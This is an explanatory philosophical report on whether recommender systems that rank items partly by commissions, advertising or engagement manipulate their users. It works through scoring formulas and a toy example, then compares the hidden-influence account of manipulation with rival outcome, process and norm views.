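# Manipulation by Recommender Systems That Serve Other Parties' Business Goals

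## How recommender systems rank options and how business goals enter the ranking

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to each of many options, then decides which to show and in what order. Amazon, Netflix, Spotify, YouTube, Booking.com and most social media feeds depend on one because they hold far more than anyone could look through. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) write that recommender systems relieve choice overload by filtering out options that are irrelevant to the user, which helps people with limited time and attention choose more easily and more in line with their own interests. They also note a widespread suspicion that the same systems steer people toward someone else's goals.

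The other party is usually a business. Hotels and record labels want a place near the top of the list, advertisers want attention, and the platform that runs the system wants revenue. Here, a third-party business goal is a commercial aim of anyone other than the user, so the platform counts as a third party even though it owns the software. Philosophers disagree about when steering users toward such goals amounts to manipulation. Part of their disagreement depends on what the software does and what its builders meant it to do, so we first explain how it works.

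### Predicting what a person will like

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, describe a recommender system as a function that takes information about a user's preferences and predicts how that user would rate each item. Engineers make this prediction in two main ways.

Content-based filtering recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. In an example from Spotify, someone who plays a lot of pop music gets more pop songs because the tracks share a genre and other recorded characteristics. Collaborative filtering bases recommendations on the choices of people with similar histories. Booking.com's *How we work* (2025) describes one traveller who often books in Paris, Barcelona and Rome, and another who books in those three cities and also in Berlin and Madrid. The system may therefore predict that the first traveller would like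 Berlin and Madrid too, and it needs no information about what either city is like to do so. Most commercially successful systems use collaborative filtering or a mixture of the two methods.

Social media recommender systems predict how a user will engage with a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommendation and authenticity, notes that age, location and social connections help determine which users count as similar, but that past behaviour on the platform matters most. He compares the reasoning to an actuary's. An insurer sets a young man's premium using the accident record of young men, and a recommender system likewise predicts a user's behaviour from that of groups the user belongs to. Such predictions can be accurate on average and still wrong about a particular user.

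### From millions of items to one screen

The general design of recommender systems is well known, though platforms keep the details secret. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and finds much the same sequence of steps across platforms. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that the user might plausibly want, often using a smaller, less computationally demanding version of the model used in later steps. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for instance so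 that a single author does not fill the screen, and the user sees the items at the top.

The score does most of the deciding. Thorburn and his co-authors give a simplified version of the formula behind it, which Brown reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time)
− 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any particular platform. Pr(like) is the probability that this user will press "like" if the post appears on the screen, as predicted by a model trained on past behaviour. Pr(comment) and Pr(share) are the equivalent probabilities for commenting and sharing. Expected dwell time is the predicted time the user will spend looking at the post. Together, these four terms measure predicted engagement, where "engagement" is the industry's term for clicking, liking, commenting,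 watching and similar actions. The last three terms concern the post itself rather than the user's reaction, and estimate the probability that it comes from a fake account, that it is low-quality news, and that it is clickbait. These terms are subtracted, so a suspect post ranks lower.

The numbers in front of the terms are weights that reflect how much the platform values each outcome. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 10. If a user has a 30% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of sharing it, the post scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A second post, with a 10% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a share, scores 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 and ranks higher. If the platform later values sharing less and lowers its weight to 4, the scores become 0.34 and 0.30, and the first post ranks higher even though the predictions about the user haven't changed.

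X (formerly Twitter) made its ranking weights public in August 2026, when it released the code for its "For You" feed, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guided reading of that code, X's model predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of about sixty actions on a post. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and -234 for reporting the post. Reports are so rare that their probabilities need a large weight to affect the score. The weights apply to predictions about this one viewer, not to counts of what other people have already done, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The code then adjusts the total. For example, an author's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5%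 of its score, and a post from an account the viewer does not follow loses a quarter of its score.

### Where payment comes in

Nothing in the simplified formula refers to money, but adding money takes only one more term. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, reviewed 135 papers on systems that aim directly at profit. The profit-aware methods among them share an assumption, which is that the items most relevant to the user are often not the ones worth most to the business. One method scores each item as

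δ × (predicted relevance) + (1 − δ) × (profit)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the user's predicted interest alone decides the order, and as δ falls, profit counts for more. A formula for sponsored items has the same shape, with advertising revenue in place of profit and a limit on how many sponsored items one list may contain. Other methods put a floor under relevance, so that a lucrative item the user would probably not want is out of the running before profit counts.

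Booking.com states on its help page *How we work* that clicks, bookings and bookings net of cancellations matter most to a property's position. It says other factors can also influence the ranking, including how much commission the property pays and how quickly it usually pays it. Properties in the "Preferred Partner" programme pay a higher commission and carry a thumbs-up badge. A property with an "Ad" badge has paid for its place in the results.

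Advertisements and higher commissions affect ranking differently. According to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023), a seller who pays per click can take a reserved top spot regardless of its ordinary rank, and the platform has to mark that spot as an advertisement. A seller who pays extra commission gets a boost from its ordinary rank, and the boost is combined with everything else in the score. This boost is harder to notice, which matters for the ethics. The authority observes that moving a paying hotel up a list sorted by price would leave the list visibly out of order, while a list headed "recommended" draws on so many inputs that no position in it looks wrong.

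To measure the effect of such boosts, the authority ran 785 automated searches on a large, unnamed travel site in autumn 2020. The searches covered 68 cities and returned about 443,000 listings. About 37% of the hotels paid for a permanent boost through a partner programme, but these hotels filled 85.5% of the places on the first page. The authority's statistical model ranked an average hotel in a city with many competitors 397th without any boost and 114th with both a permanent and a temporary one. Part of that gap may have other causes, because popular hotels were more likely to buy the permanent boost, and the researchers had no data on clicks or complaints and used the number of reviews as a stand-in for demand. But the gap is 283 places, and factors missing from the model seem unlikely to explain all of it.

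In music, artists and labels pay through a discount. When they enter a song in Discovery Mode, Spotify keeps a commission on its streams in the parts of the service where the scheme runs, and the song becomes more likely to appear in personalised listening sessions. Spotify says that it recommends only songs a listener will very probably enjoy. If so, this is a relevance floor of the kind just described. *Dance to my Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) uses a theoretical economic model of the scheme and finds that the platform ends up promoting the cheapest content available and that what users listen to gets worse. The travel agency eDreams describes a milder arrangement, in which incentives from partners may affect the placement of similar offers, provided that the offers are already competitive and match the search.

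A platform can also favour its own products. No outside party pays for this, but the platform's margin can enter the score where a commission would. De Biasio and colleagues describe a family of methods that direct customers' attention to a firm's own goods to generate extra sales. Spotify's help page mentions the cost of content as a commercial consideration, which works the same way because a platform earns more when people play recordings it pays less for.

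Engagement is the hardest business goal to see in a scoring formula because it needs no separate term. A site that lives on advertising, such as YouTube, earns more when people click and watch more, and a subscription service such as Netflix earns more when people stay subscribed. Ordinary weights on clicks and viewing time may therefore already serve the platform's income. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a one-page guide for policymakers, describes the whole process as a search for the items most advantageous to the platform's goals. Thorburn and colleagues describe the score more mildly, as a combination of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society. Both descriptions can be true of the same formula, because a click is both some evidence of the user's interest and a source of revenue. The weight alone does not show which of the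 two the engineers had in mind.

Business goals also affect the steps before and after scoring. Booking.com lists only properties that have a contract with it, so a hotel without one is never a candidate, however well it would suit the guest. On X, the code that inserts advertisements can reorder ordinary posts after ranking so that each advertisement appears beside suitable material. The influence of business goals can also vary between customers. De Biasio and his co-authors describe a method by Hosanagar that favours profitable items while the customer trusts the system. When trust falls below a threshold, the method switches to the most relevant items until trust recovers. In an online study, it produced more sales revenue than a content-based recommender system.

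### One screen, three causes

A small example shows what these arrangements cost a user. A platform has three options, A, B and C. Each has a fit, meaning how well it really suits the user on a scale from 0 to 1, and each pays the platform something if the user takes it. The platform ranks by fit plus a weight times payment. (This is the δ formula rescaled, with a weight of 1 corresponding to δ = 0.5.)

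| Option | Fit | Payment | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.74 | **0.84** | 0.94 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | **1.10** |

With a weight of 0, payment has no effect and A comes first. With a weight of 1, B comes first, and a user who takes the top option gets a fit of 0.74 instead of 0.80, a loss of 0.06. With a weight of 2, C comes first and the loss is 0.30. The loss rises only when the top option changes. A stays first until the weight reaches 0.75, so a platform could give payment some influence without making this user worse off. B then leads up to a weight of 1.2, and C leads beyond that. A relevance floor of 0.60 would have excluded C at any weight but would not have stopped B from displacing A.

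A skewed ranking is an order that someone has deliberately shifted away from predicted fit to favour a third party's business goal. The orders at weights 1 and 2 are both skewed.

Suppose the weight is 0 again, so payment plays no part, but the system estimates A's fit at 0.70 when the true figure is 0.80. Perhaps people with similar histories did not like A and this user is an exception. B then ranks first with 0.74, followed by A with 0.70 and C with 0.50. A user who takes B loses 0.06, the same amount as when payment skewed the ranking. The cause this time is an inaccurate prediction, meaning an unintentional error in estimating what suits the user. Milano and colleagues list inaccurate recommendations among the immediate harms a recommender system can do.

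A user also could not tell skew from a misestimate, because a weight of 1 and the misestimate both rank B first, then A, then C. An investigator who could compare many screens would have a better chance, because skew consistently favors options that pay, while ordinary errors should affect paying and non-paying options alike. But the investigator could still mistake popularity for skew. If popular hotels buy more boosts, as the Danish authority found for permanent boosts, paying hotels would appear near the top somewhat more often even without skew.

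The system can also rank B first when no payment enters the score. Suppose that it ranks by the probability of a click and estimates those probabilities correctly: 0.45 for B, which has a striking photograph, 0.30 for A and 0.20 for C. The order is again B, A, C, and the loss is again 0.06. The error here is a "wrong target", meaning that the system predicts what the user would click instead of what would suit the user.

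No platform can directly observe how well a recommendation fits a user, so it has to rank by some other target. Milano and colleagues point out that what counts as a good recommendation depends on the setting: a shop may count a purchase as success, and a news site may use clicks as a stand-in for relevance. Such stand-ins can be badly misleading. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard psychological scale of 19 values. They also scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person has chosen, and "For You" feed, which the ranking system fills. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be promoted into "For You" than posts that agreed with them. According to *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees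 With You* (2026), an account of the study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this happens because people engage more with posts they disagree with, and X's system treats engagement as interest. A clash with someone's values is not quite the same as poor fit, since a person may want to know what opponents are writing. But the finding does show that what a system accurately learns from people's behaviour can differ from what they say they care about, and Brown argues that clicks and viewing time are poor guides to considered wants in general.

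In practice, the causes overlap. A platform funded by advertising may choose clicks as its target because clicks bring in revenue, and then the wrong target serves a third-party business goal even though the score includes no payment. A skewed ranking also starts from estimates of fit, which may be mistaken. The example separates the causes so that we can ask which of them, if any, is manipulation. In each case, the user sees the same screen, takes B, and is 0.06 worse off than with A, so neither the screen nor the loss shows whether the cause was a skewed ranking, an inaccurate prediction, or a wrong target.

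## Manipulation as hidden influence: Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum

If putting B first for payment could be manipulation but putting it first by mistake could not, the difference must lie in something other than what the user sees and loses. One prominent proposal is that manipulation is influence that the influencer intends to go unnoticed. In *Online Manipulation*, a law-review paper, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter paper for policymakers, they add that a manipulator does this intentionally, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides. An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

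The definition in the policy paper includes targeting and the exploitation of weaknesses, but Susser and colleagues say in the longer paper that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition. Influencers exploit a person's weaknesses to keep the influence hidden from them, and targeting makes this more effective, which is why Susser and colleagues worry more about targeted influence.

The influencer must also intend the influence to stay hidden. People expect much of what affects their choices to go unnoticed by accident, but not that someone is secretly arranging their surroundings, as the producers do in *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

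Influence also has to succeed to count as manipulation. Just as a lie deceives only someone who believes it, a platform has manipulated a user only if its hidden influence affected the user's decision. Outsiders can rarely establish this, so Susser and colleagues concentrate on "manipulative practices", methods that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, whether or not they work every time.

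### Two ways to change a decision

Influence can change the options a person has or how the person understands them. Susser and colleagues illustrate both with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She might change how they understand their options by arguing that shoppers stay out late in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission. If the argument fails, she can change the options themselves by offering overtime pay. Both approaches are persuasion, because she makes her case openly and the staff remain free to refuse.

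If the staff refuse, she can threaten to fire them or point a gun at them. This is coercion, which removes every acceptable option except the one the coercer wants. Coercion is usually far worse than persuasion, but it is just as open, because staff who give in know what they are doing and could explain afterwards that they had no choice.

Now suppose the manager has no authority to fire anyone, or the gun is fake. The staff know she is pressuring them, but she has misled them about their options. Susser and colleagues call this deception and treat it as one kind of manipulation.

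Manipulators can also influence people without saying anything false. Someone who is losing an argument with a partner may casually mention last week's unrelated quarrel, knowing that the partner still feels guilty about it. Minnesota told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping that the rest would too. The figure was true, but Susser and colleagues think the message may still have been manipulative if the state conveyed it in a way that hid its purpose.

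Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's test is whether the person is aware of the influence, which they separate from whether the person decides rationally. Someone who cleans the house because a partner falsely says that a parent is coming to visit has reasoned well from a false belief, but has still been manipulated. Someone who knowingly gives in to a silly temptation has reasoned badly, but has not been manipulated. Susser and colleagues add that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels "played".

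### The two martini cases

In an older theory, the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulators push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Susser and colleagues reply with two stories about someone who loves martinis.

In one case, she shouldn't drink. Her friends know this, but they don't want to feel like the only drinkers, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. In the other case, she plans to spend the evening drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Different friends, who know that she worries about her weight, post articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she will probably see them. She reads the articles, unaware that her friends planned this, and decides not to drink.

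Susser and colleagues conclude that the friends with the articles manipulated her and the friends with the martinis did not, even though the articles led her to a better decision and the martinis to a worse one. For them, then, manipulation does not mean making someone decide worse. She could see what the friends with the martinis were trying to do, so she could weigh their influence and resist it, and the choice to drink was hers. She could not do this with the articles, and she would feel manipulated if she later found out why her friends had posted them.

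People will disagree about whether the friends manipulated her with the articles. The articles gave her a relevant reason, one she would also have had if she had come across them by chance. Her friends hid their plan from her, but nothing about alcohol. Susser and colleagues would answer that she took the decision to be her own when her friends had in fact steered it. Whether such hidden steering is enough for manipulation matters for recommender systems, because they routinely choose which true items to show people based on what those people are expected to do next. If the friends did manipulate her, then a platform cannot clear itself by showing that its users ended up better off.

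### Weaknesses and the technology that finds them

Some weaknesses that manipulators exploit are common to almost everyone. People give too much weight to the first number they hear, to examples that come easily to mind, and to the way a choice is worded. Other weaknesses are particular to one person, such as a fear, a debt or a bad week. Susser and colleagues consider a banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website unlikely to influence anyone covertly. But they would call it manipulative to show a psychiatrist's advertisement only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the times of day when those people probably feel worst.

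Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe three things that digital technology adds. One is data about what each person is susceptible to, drawn from records of what they buy, read and look at. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied that it used this to target advertisements. If it had, Susser and colleagues write, the practice would be manipulative "beyond any doubt".

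Platforms also control the setting in which people choose, which behavioural economists call the choice architecture. A "nudge" is a change to that setting that steers people without removing options. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if the cafeteria were arranged differently for every person who walked in. Websites and apps already do this, and he includes recommender services such as Yelp among the tools that now determine which options people see and how those options look.

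People stop noticing tools they use often, as a carpenter thinks about the nail rather than the hammer. Someone scrolling through hotels on a phone likewise pays attention to the hotels and not the software that chose them. Susser gives the example of Garmin Connect, a fitness app. When it detects that a user has walked less than usual, it shows a graph of the decline next to "10 Healthy Work Habits", one of which is a disguised advertisement for a $40 sleep programme.

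On this view, habit alone cannot make an influence manipulative, because someone has to intend the influence to be hidden. A platform has not hidden anything just because its users have stopped paying attention, but their inattention makes it easier for the platform to hide something.

The requirement that manipulation be hidden also rules some practices out. Susser and colleagues consider several methods that the ride-hailing company Uber has used on its drivers. They count maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand as manipulative, because the maps misled drivers about where they could earn more. Queuing the next ride before the current one ends pressures drivers, but they can see what is happening. Messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" exploit people's liking for round goals, but openly and without much targeting. Susser and colleagues do not count the queuing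 or the messages as manipulative, although they allow that queuing may be wrong for other reasons. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly matched the earnings goals to the dates when each driver's bills were due.

### Why autonomy comes before money

Commercial manipulation can lead people to buy things they do not need or to pay too much. Susser and colleagues take this financial harm seriously, but they say it follows from a deeper harm to autonomy, which is governing one's choices by reasons and aims one accepts as one's own. Autonomy requires that people be able to think a choice through and act on the result, and that they be able, on reflection, to endorse their reasons as their own. Hidden influence damages both abilities, because people cannot think properly about a choice that someone has secretly arranged, and they cannot endorse reasons that they do not know are moving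 them.

The main argument for ranking the harms this way uses the case of a kindly manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat better, exercise and work hard. The person is healthier and perhaps richer, so any remaining complaint cannot be about welfare. Susser and colleagues think a complaint does remain, because the person no longer understands their own behaviour. They compare this to waking up without a bad habit one had fought for a lifetime, and feeling glad but also confused and suspicious. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

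On this account, manipulation harms the way people decide, so someone can be manipulated into doing what they would have done anyway. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is not always wrong, since saving a life could outweigh the harm, and note that people tolerate more interference in shopping than in politics.

Ranking lost autonomy above lost money is less convincing for small purchases. Scanlon says he feels even more strongly about choosing his career than his furniture, and few people express who they are through a hotel for one night. Someone who overpaid for the room may reasonably care more about the money. Susser and colleagues would probably reply that they worry about hidden influence becoming a normal part of daily life, with effects that add up over thousands of small choices. That is a reason to object to the general practice, but it does not show that losing autonomy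 is worse than losing money in each booking.

### Sunstein's objection and the reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudging, agrees that manipulators often hide what they are doing, but he does not think hiddenness defines manipulation. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He says it is unclear what "transparency" means here, and that something in full view can manipulate people. One of his examples is the graphic health warning on a cigarette pack, which is plainly visible and arguably manipulative. Another is a film that opens by announcing that it contains subliminal advertising, meaning messages too brief for viewers to notice.

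In a later book, Sunstein asks what an influencer would have to reveal. Must a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packs also explain the psychology that makes them work? If so, almost every influence is hidden, because people rarely know all the causes of their choices.

Susser and colleagues answer that people do not need to know all the causes, because they can rely on reliable assumptions instead. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can guess roughly why it is there and how it works: health officials want people to stop smoking, and are using information, fear and disgust to persuade them. An influence is hidden when it defeats such assumptions. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, the public would have been wrong about who was influencing them and why, and would rightly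 feel manipulated.

This answers the question about cigarette packs well. It can also deal with the announced subliminal advertising, because viewers who heard the announcement still cannot see the individual messages or tell what they are for.

Susser and colleagues also argue that Sunstein's word "sufficiently" is itself a value judgment. Sunstein accepts that the police may secretly manipulate a kidnapper, and they ask why, if that is justified, the kidnapper's deliberation does not count as sufficiently engaged. Sunstein had already answered this in a note to his 2015 draft, where he explains that "sufficiently" refers to how much reflection takes place and that whether the influence is justified is a separate matter. He has kept his position since, writing in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) that many cases of manipulation involve trickery or covert influence, which leaves room for cases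 that involve neither.

The reply makes hiddenness depend on what people assume, which can change. If everyone came to expect bribery behind health warnings, the alcohol industry's scheme would no longer count as hidden. Susser and colleagues say people "ought to be able to assume" that nobody is secretly meddling with their choices, which suggests they mean the assumptions people are entitled to make. But deciding what people are entitled to assume requires a value judgment, so their test depends on values no less than Sunstein's does.

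### Paid ranking and the A, B, C example

Susser and colleagues' reply is easy to apply to platforms that sell better places in a list of recommendations, though they do not discuss such platforms. A user who sees a list headed "recommended for you" will naturally assume that the options near the top are there because they suit the user. If payment helped to put them there and the platform does not say so, the user is wrong about why the list looks as it does, much as the smokers were wrong about the pictures. The closest case that Susser and colleagues assess is "native advertising", advertisements made to look like ordinary articles or posts, which they call an especially clear example of a manipulative practice.

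Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it influences diners without their noticing. A ranked list need not be manipulative, even though people tend to take what is at the top. Users of a recommender system expect the best option to come first and use the list for that reason. An order based on fit does what they assume it does, whereas diners have no comparable assumption about the food at eye level.

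The table applies Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view to the earlier example, in which A suits the user best, B slightly less well and C much less well. The verdicts are this report's own application of that view.

| How the platform ranks | Top option | Loss if the user takes it | Verdict on the hidden influence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fit, correctly estimated | A | 0 | Not manipulation |
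| By fit plus undisclosed payment, weight 0.5 | A | 0 | A manipulative practice, but this user is unaffected |
| By fit plus undisclosed payment, weight 1 | B | 0.06 | Manipulation, if the platform means payment to go unnoticed |
| By fit plus undisclosed payment, weight 2 | C | 0.30 | The same, with a larger loss |
| By fit, with A underestimated | B | 0.06 | Not manipulation, because nobody intended it |
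| By predicted clicks | B | 0.06 | Depends on what the platform knows and lets users believe |

With a weight of 0.5, payment enters the score, but the user sees A, B and C in the same order as without it. Susser and colleagues say that a person can be manipulated without choosing differently, because manipulation interferes with how people decide. Here, though, payment doesn't affect how the user decides either. Since an attempt counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, this user has not been manipulated. The platform is still using a method that will manipulate other users whose options are closer in score.

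In the click case, B comes first because it has a striking photograph. A platform that believes clicks show what suits people has made a mistake. But suppose it knows that they often don't, and ranks by clicks because they bring in money. If it still heads the list "recommended for you", it is relying on its users' false assumption that the list is ranked by what suits them, just as the platform that sells places does.

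Intention is harder to establish when a platform says nothing about payment, since it may have planned to conceal the payment or nobody may have thought to mention it. The idea of a manipulative practice helps here, because one can ask what a reasonable person would expect users to believe. The Danish competition authority pointed out that a boosted hotel in a "recommended" list does not look out of place, so a platform can hardly expect users to spot it.

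Some platforms disclose part of this influence. Booking.com, for example, explains on its help page that commission can affect a property's position. Susser and colleagues doubt that general notices are enough, because people would need to know who is influencing them, how and why, and a notice tends to be either too short to tell them or too long to read. Experiments could test whether labels beside individual items work better.

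### Manipulation in the open

The most common objection to the hidden influence view is that some manipulation is not hidden. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) collect several examples in *Online manipulation*, a survey of the debate. One, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is the blatant guilt trip, in which a person can see exactly what a relative is doing but feels guilty and gives in anyway. In another, someone watches a documentary about the outdoors, sees advertisements for camping gear straight afterwards, and complains about being manipulated. If manipulation were hidden by definition, the complaint would make no sense, because the person has noticed the influence. Jongepier and Klenk also ask whether internet users, after years of news stories about Facebook, do not already know that Netflix's autoplay and Facebook's feed are steering them.

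Susser and colleagues treat cases of open influence as they treated the friends with the martinis, and do not count them as manipulation. People who know about the pressure are coerced if they cannot resist it, and have acted on bad reasons if they can resist it but don't.

Calling irresistible temptation a form of coercion is a stretch. Susser and colleagues explain coercion both as offering an incentive that the person cannot resist and as removing every acceptable alternative, and they treat the two as equivalent. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again so as to beat her to a promotion. The colleague may be unable to resist, which would fit the first explanation, but the second doesn't apply because staying sober is still a perfectly acceptable alternative.

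It is also odd to say that people who give in to a guilt trip have merely acted on bad reasons. Susser and colleagues call persuasion the standard form of respectful influence, and a guilt trip is not respectful. They could reply that guilt-tripping is wrong but not manipulative, which they suggest may also be true of Uber's ride queuing. That reply is consistent, but it makes their idea of manipulation narrower than most people's.

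In the policy paper, Susser and colleagues suggest that people who seem to manipulate openly are usually trying to do it covertly and failing. This explains the resented advertisement quite well, because the viewer who complains has noticed an attempt to manipulate them, and it makes sense to be annoyed at an attempt. Jongepier and Klenk note that a defender could say the same of Netflix and Facebook, which may still be trying to hide how they steer people even if many users have noticed. But the suggestion does not explain the case of a relative who knows that the guilt trip is obvious and carries on because it works.

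Another reply, which Jongepier and Klenk also set out, is that people may know in general that Facebook manipulates them and still not know it in the moment, while they are absorbed in the feed. The reply can be made stronger for recommender systems, because even a fully alert user may not know how payment changed a particular ranking. Suppose the user in the example knows that payment affects the ranking and sees B, A and C in that order. She cannot tell whether payment lifted B above A or whether B suits her better. Susser and colleagues value awareness because it lets people weigh an influence and defend themselves against it, but this user can only distrust the whole list because she cannot correct it.

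A rough idea of the influence was enough for the smoker because it included the direction, since the picture is plainly there to put people off cigarettes. A user can know that platforms take commission without knowing which hotel the platform is promoting, or how strongly. So paid ranking can remain hidden even from users who know that it happens.

The open guilt trip is still a problem for the hidden influence view, because the person knows who is applying the pressure, how, and in which direction. Defenders of the view must say it isn't manipulation. Anyone who disagrees needs a definition that doesn't require hiddenness, such as the careless influence view, according to which manipulators choose whatever works without caring whether it shows reasons to the other person.

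## Jongepier and Klenk's map of rival accounts, and manipulation as careless influence

Several definitions of manipulation do not require it to be hidden, and Jongepier and Klenk cover most of them in the chapter that the open guilt trip example came from. They chart the positions that philosophers have taken without arguing for any one of them. The chapter is part of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a 2022 collection of twenty chapters that they edited. In their *Introduction and overview of chapters*, they explain that they mean to help readers see what is at stake in the rest of the book, not to settle the questions.

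Klenk wrote the first draft of the chapter's pages on definitions, and in his own papers he defends one of the views they describe, that manipulation is careless influence. The chapter lists problems for that view as well as for the others.

### Telling manipulation from its neighbours

Jongepier and Klenk organise the debate around what they call the demarcation problem of how to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Susser and colleagues' answer is that manipulation is hidden, while persuasion and coercion both happen in the open. Anyone who denies that manipulation must be hidden needs another way to distinguish it.

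Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor persuasion does not work. Jongepier and Klenk point out that coercion and persuasion are not well understood either, so the definition would be unclear. It would also be too broad. In an example from Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, yawning spreads from one person to the next without argument or threat, but someone who yawns on a train is not manipulating the other passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds that anyone who defined manipulation this way, and thought it always wrong, would have to conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence.

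Jongepier and Klenk sort the better accounts of manipulation into three families. Outcome views identify manipulation by its effects, process views by how it works on a person, and norm views by a standard it breaks.

### Outcome views and process views

It is natural to think of manipulation as influence that damages a person's interests, because the clearest cases end badly. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Online, people pay too much for things they do not need, or scroll through bad news for hours.

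Helpful nudges are a problem for the view that manipulation is bad for the person manipulated. A cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level wants diners to be better off and may well succeed, yet Jongepier and Klenk think that some nudges of this kind are manipulative. They think flattery at the start of a romance may also be manipulative, and both people may enjoy it. A defender of the view could answer that the nudge is bad for the diners in one respect, because there was a better way to influence them, even if they gain overall.

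Jongepier and Klenk grant this reply, but they have another objection that it does not answer. Coercion usually damages people's interests too, as do many events that nobody causes, so we cannot identify manipulation by the damage. In the A, B, C example, the user would have lost the same amount whatever had put B first.

Other outcome views define manipulation by a loss of autonomy, and they have similar problems. A robber with a gun also takes away autonomy, but through coercion. Manipulation can also make people more autonomous, if it brings their urges into line with what they want to want. For example, someone who wishes she didn't keep putting off exercise might be glad of an app that plays on her guilt until she goes for a run. Jongepier and Klenk conclude that loss of autonomy alone cannot distinguish manipulation from coercion, though it might in combination with something else.

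Process views concern the influence itself. One view is that manipulation is hidden, and another is that it bypasses reason. The strongest example for the second view is subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it. If flashing the words "Drink Coke" on a screen could send people to the shop without any thought on their part, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation. Charm may work in a similar but milder way, by keeping people from noticing their reasons to say no.

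But everyday manipulation rarely avoids reason so completely. Feelings are often reasonable, as anger at an injustice is, so an influence that works through anger need not bypass reason. Jongepier and Klenk also use an example from Gorin, in which a politician finds that voters care deeply about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her, although she does not care about the environment at all. The voters have reasoned well, but Jongepier and Klenk think she still seems to have manipulated them, because she uses them purely as a means to office.

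Not everyone will share that judgement, since one might call her merely insincere if she keeps her promises. The case matters because much of the argument for the careless influence view depends on it, and because it has a commercial counterpart in the shop that gives accurate information only because informed customers buy more.

### Noggle's ideals and the problem of pressure

The best-known norm view is Noggle's, which Susser and colleagues tried to refute with the two martini cases. Noggle proposed in 1996 that certain ideals govern beliefs, desires and emotions. For example, people ought to believe what is true and fear things only as much as is warranted. On his view, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of such ideals, as Iago does when he gets Othello to believe something false.

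The relevant ideals are the ones the manipulator thinks apply to the other person. Noggle models this on deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes is true. This also means he doesn't have to establish which desires and emotions are objectively right. His theory covers many cases, because false beliefs, inflated fears and misplaced guilt all fall short of some ideal.

Pressure is harder to fit into this account. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a bad cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made, and a man who hates drinking but has to drink with his housemates to keep a cheap room. The wife and the reluctant drinker both seem to be manipulated, but neither falls short of any ideal. Given the threat, the wife has a good reason to eat, and her husband is counting on her to see it. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account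 of manipulation* (2020), Noggle accepts that trickery and pressure each cover only some of the clear cases, and he looks for a single account of both.

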